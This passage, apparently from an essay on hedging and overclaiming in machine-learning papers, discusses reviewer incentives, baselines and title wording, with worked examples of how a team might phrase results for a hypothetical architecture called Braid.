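Authors who hedge are at a disadvantage when their competitors don't. A paper that claims a new state of the art may look to reviewers like a larger contribution than one that reports a small, uneven gain, even when their tables are equally strong. Conferences rarely penalize excessive claims. Oh therefore wants them to change their rules for everyone at once, so that no author has to tone down an abstract alone.

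Reviewers have practical reasons to like a single winner. The six conferences in Oh's count accepted about 8,600 papers in 2021 and 20,600 in 2025, and reviewers can check a bolded number quickly. Judging whether a component explains something or whether two architectures suit different data takes much longer. Reviewers can also request a comparison with the latest state of the art for almost any paper.

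Oh advises reviewers to reconsider requests such as "add more baselines", because they push authors toward fragile first-place results. But missing baselines have produced some of the field's most misleading results. For example, early forecasting transformers beat their rivals in comparisons that left out a one-layer linear model. It is useful for reviewers to ask for a strong missing baseline, as long as the paper doesn't have to beat it to be accepted.

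Titles and abstracts are also short, so qualifications are easy to drop. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Gervais, 2026) compares sliding windows with linear attention fitted into already trained models. Gervais acknowledges in the abstract that linear attention might catch up if trained from scratch, but the title omits this. In the abstract of *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer*, Millidge (2026) writes that the method "dramatically outperforms competing methods" beyond 1 million tokens. That claim relies on a performance model of how the methods should scale, and readers could mistake it for a benchmark result.

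### Wording to fit the table

For narrow gains, Oh recommends phrases such as "ranks first on this benchmark" or "achieves lowest average error", accompanied by the win rate and effect size because readers may still take these phrases to mean general superiority. The right wording for Braid depends on which of three tables the team has.

The table from the start reports one run on two benchmarks, with averages of 80.5 for Braid and 80.2 for the older rival. The team could write: "One trained copy of Braid had the highest mean accuracy on Benchmarks A and B, 0.3 points above the older rival, which scored higher on B." The table does not support the claim "Braid outperforms the older rival", because another seed might reverse the order.

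Suppose Braid and an older rival are tuned equally and run with ten seeds on eight photograph datasets, and Braid's leads are +3.1, +2.4, +1.2, +0.6, +0.3, −0.4, −0.9 and −1.1 points. The average is 0.65, the effect size 0.43, the win rate 62.5% and the breakdown point 0.25, so Braid passes all three of Oh's tests. But the standard error of the average is 0.54 points, and two equally good architectures would show a gap this large about a quarter of the time. The team could fairly write, "Braid averaged 0.65 points above the older rival over eight photograph datasets. It won five and lost three, and without its two largest wins it would have trailed on average." They could add that Braid is worth trying on photographs, but not that it is the better photograph classifier.

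Suppose a team compares Braid with an older rival on twelve varied image datasets, using ten seeds, three model sizes and matched compute. Braid wins on eleven datasets by 0.9 to 3.0 points at every size. It loses by 0.5 points on X-rays with hairline fractures, where the team had predicted in writing that the second path would help least. The older rival was the strongest baseline available, and both architectures had the same tuning budget. The team can write: "At equal compute, between 6 and 100 million weights, Braid was more accurate than the older rival on eleven of twelve image datasets. We recommend it for image classification at these sizes, except where the answer depends on fine detail." Even these results don't support "Braid is a superior architecture", since the team hasn't trained it on text or sound, or at a billion weights.
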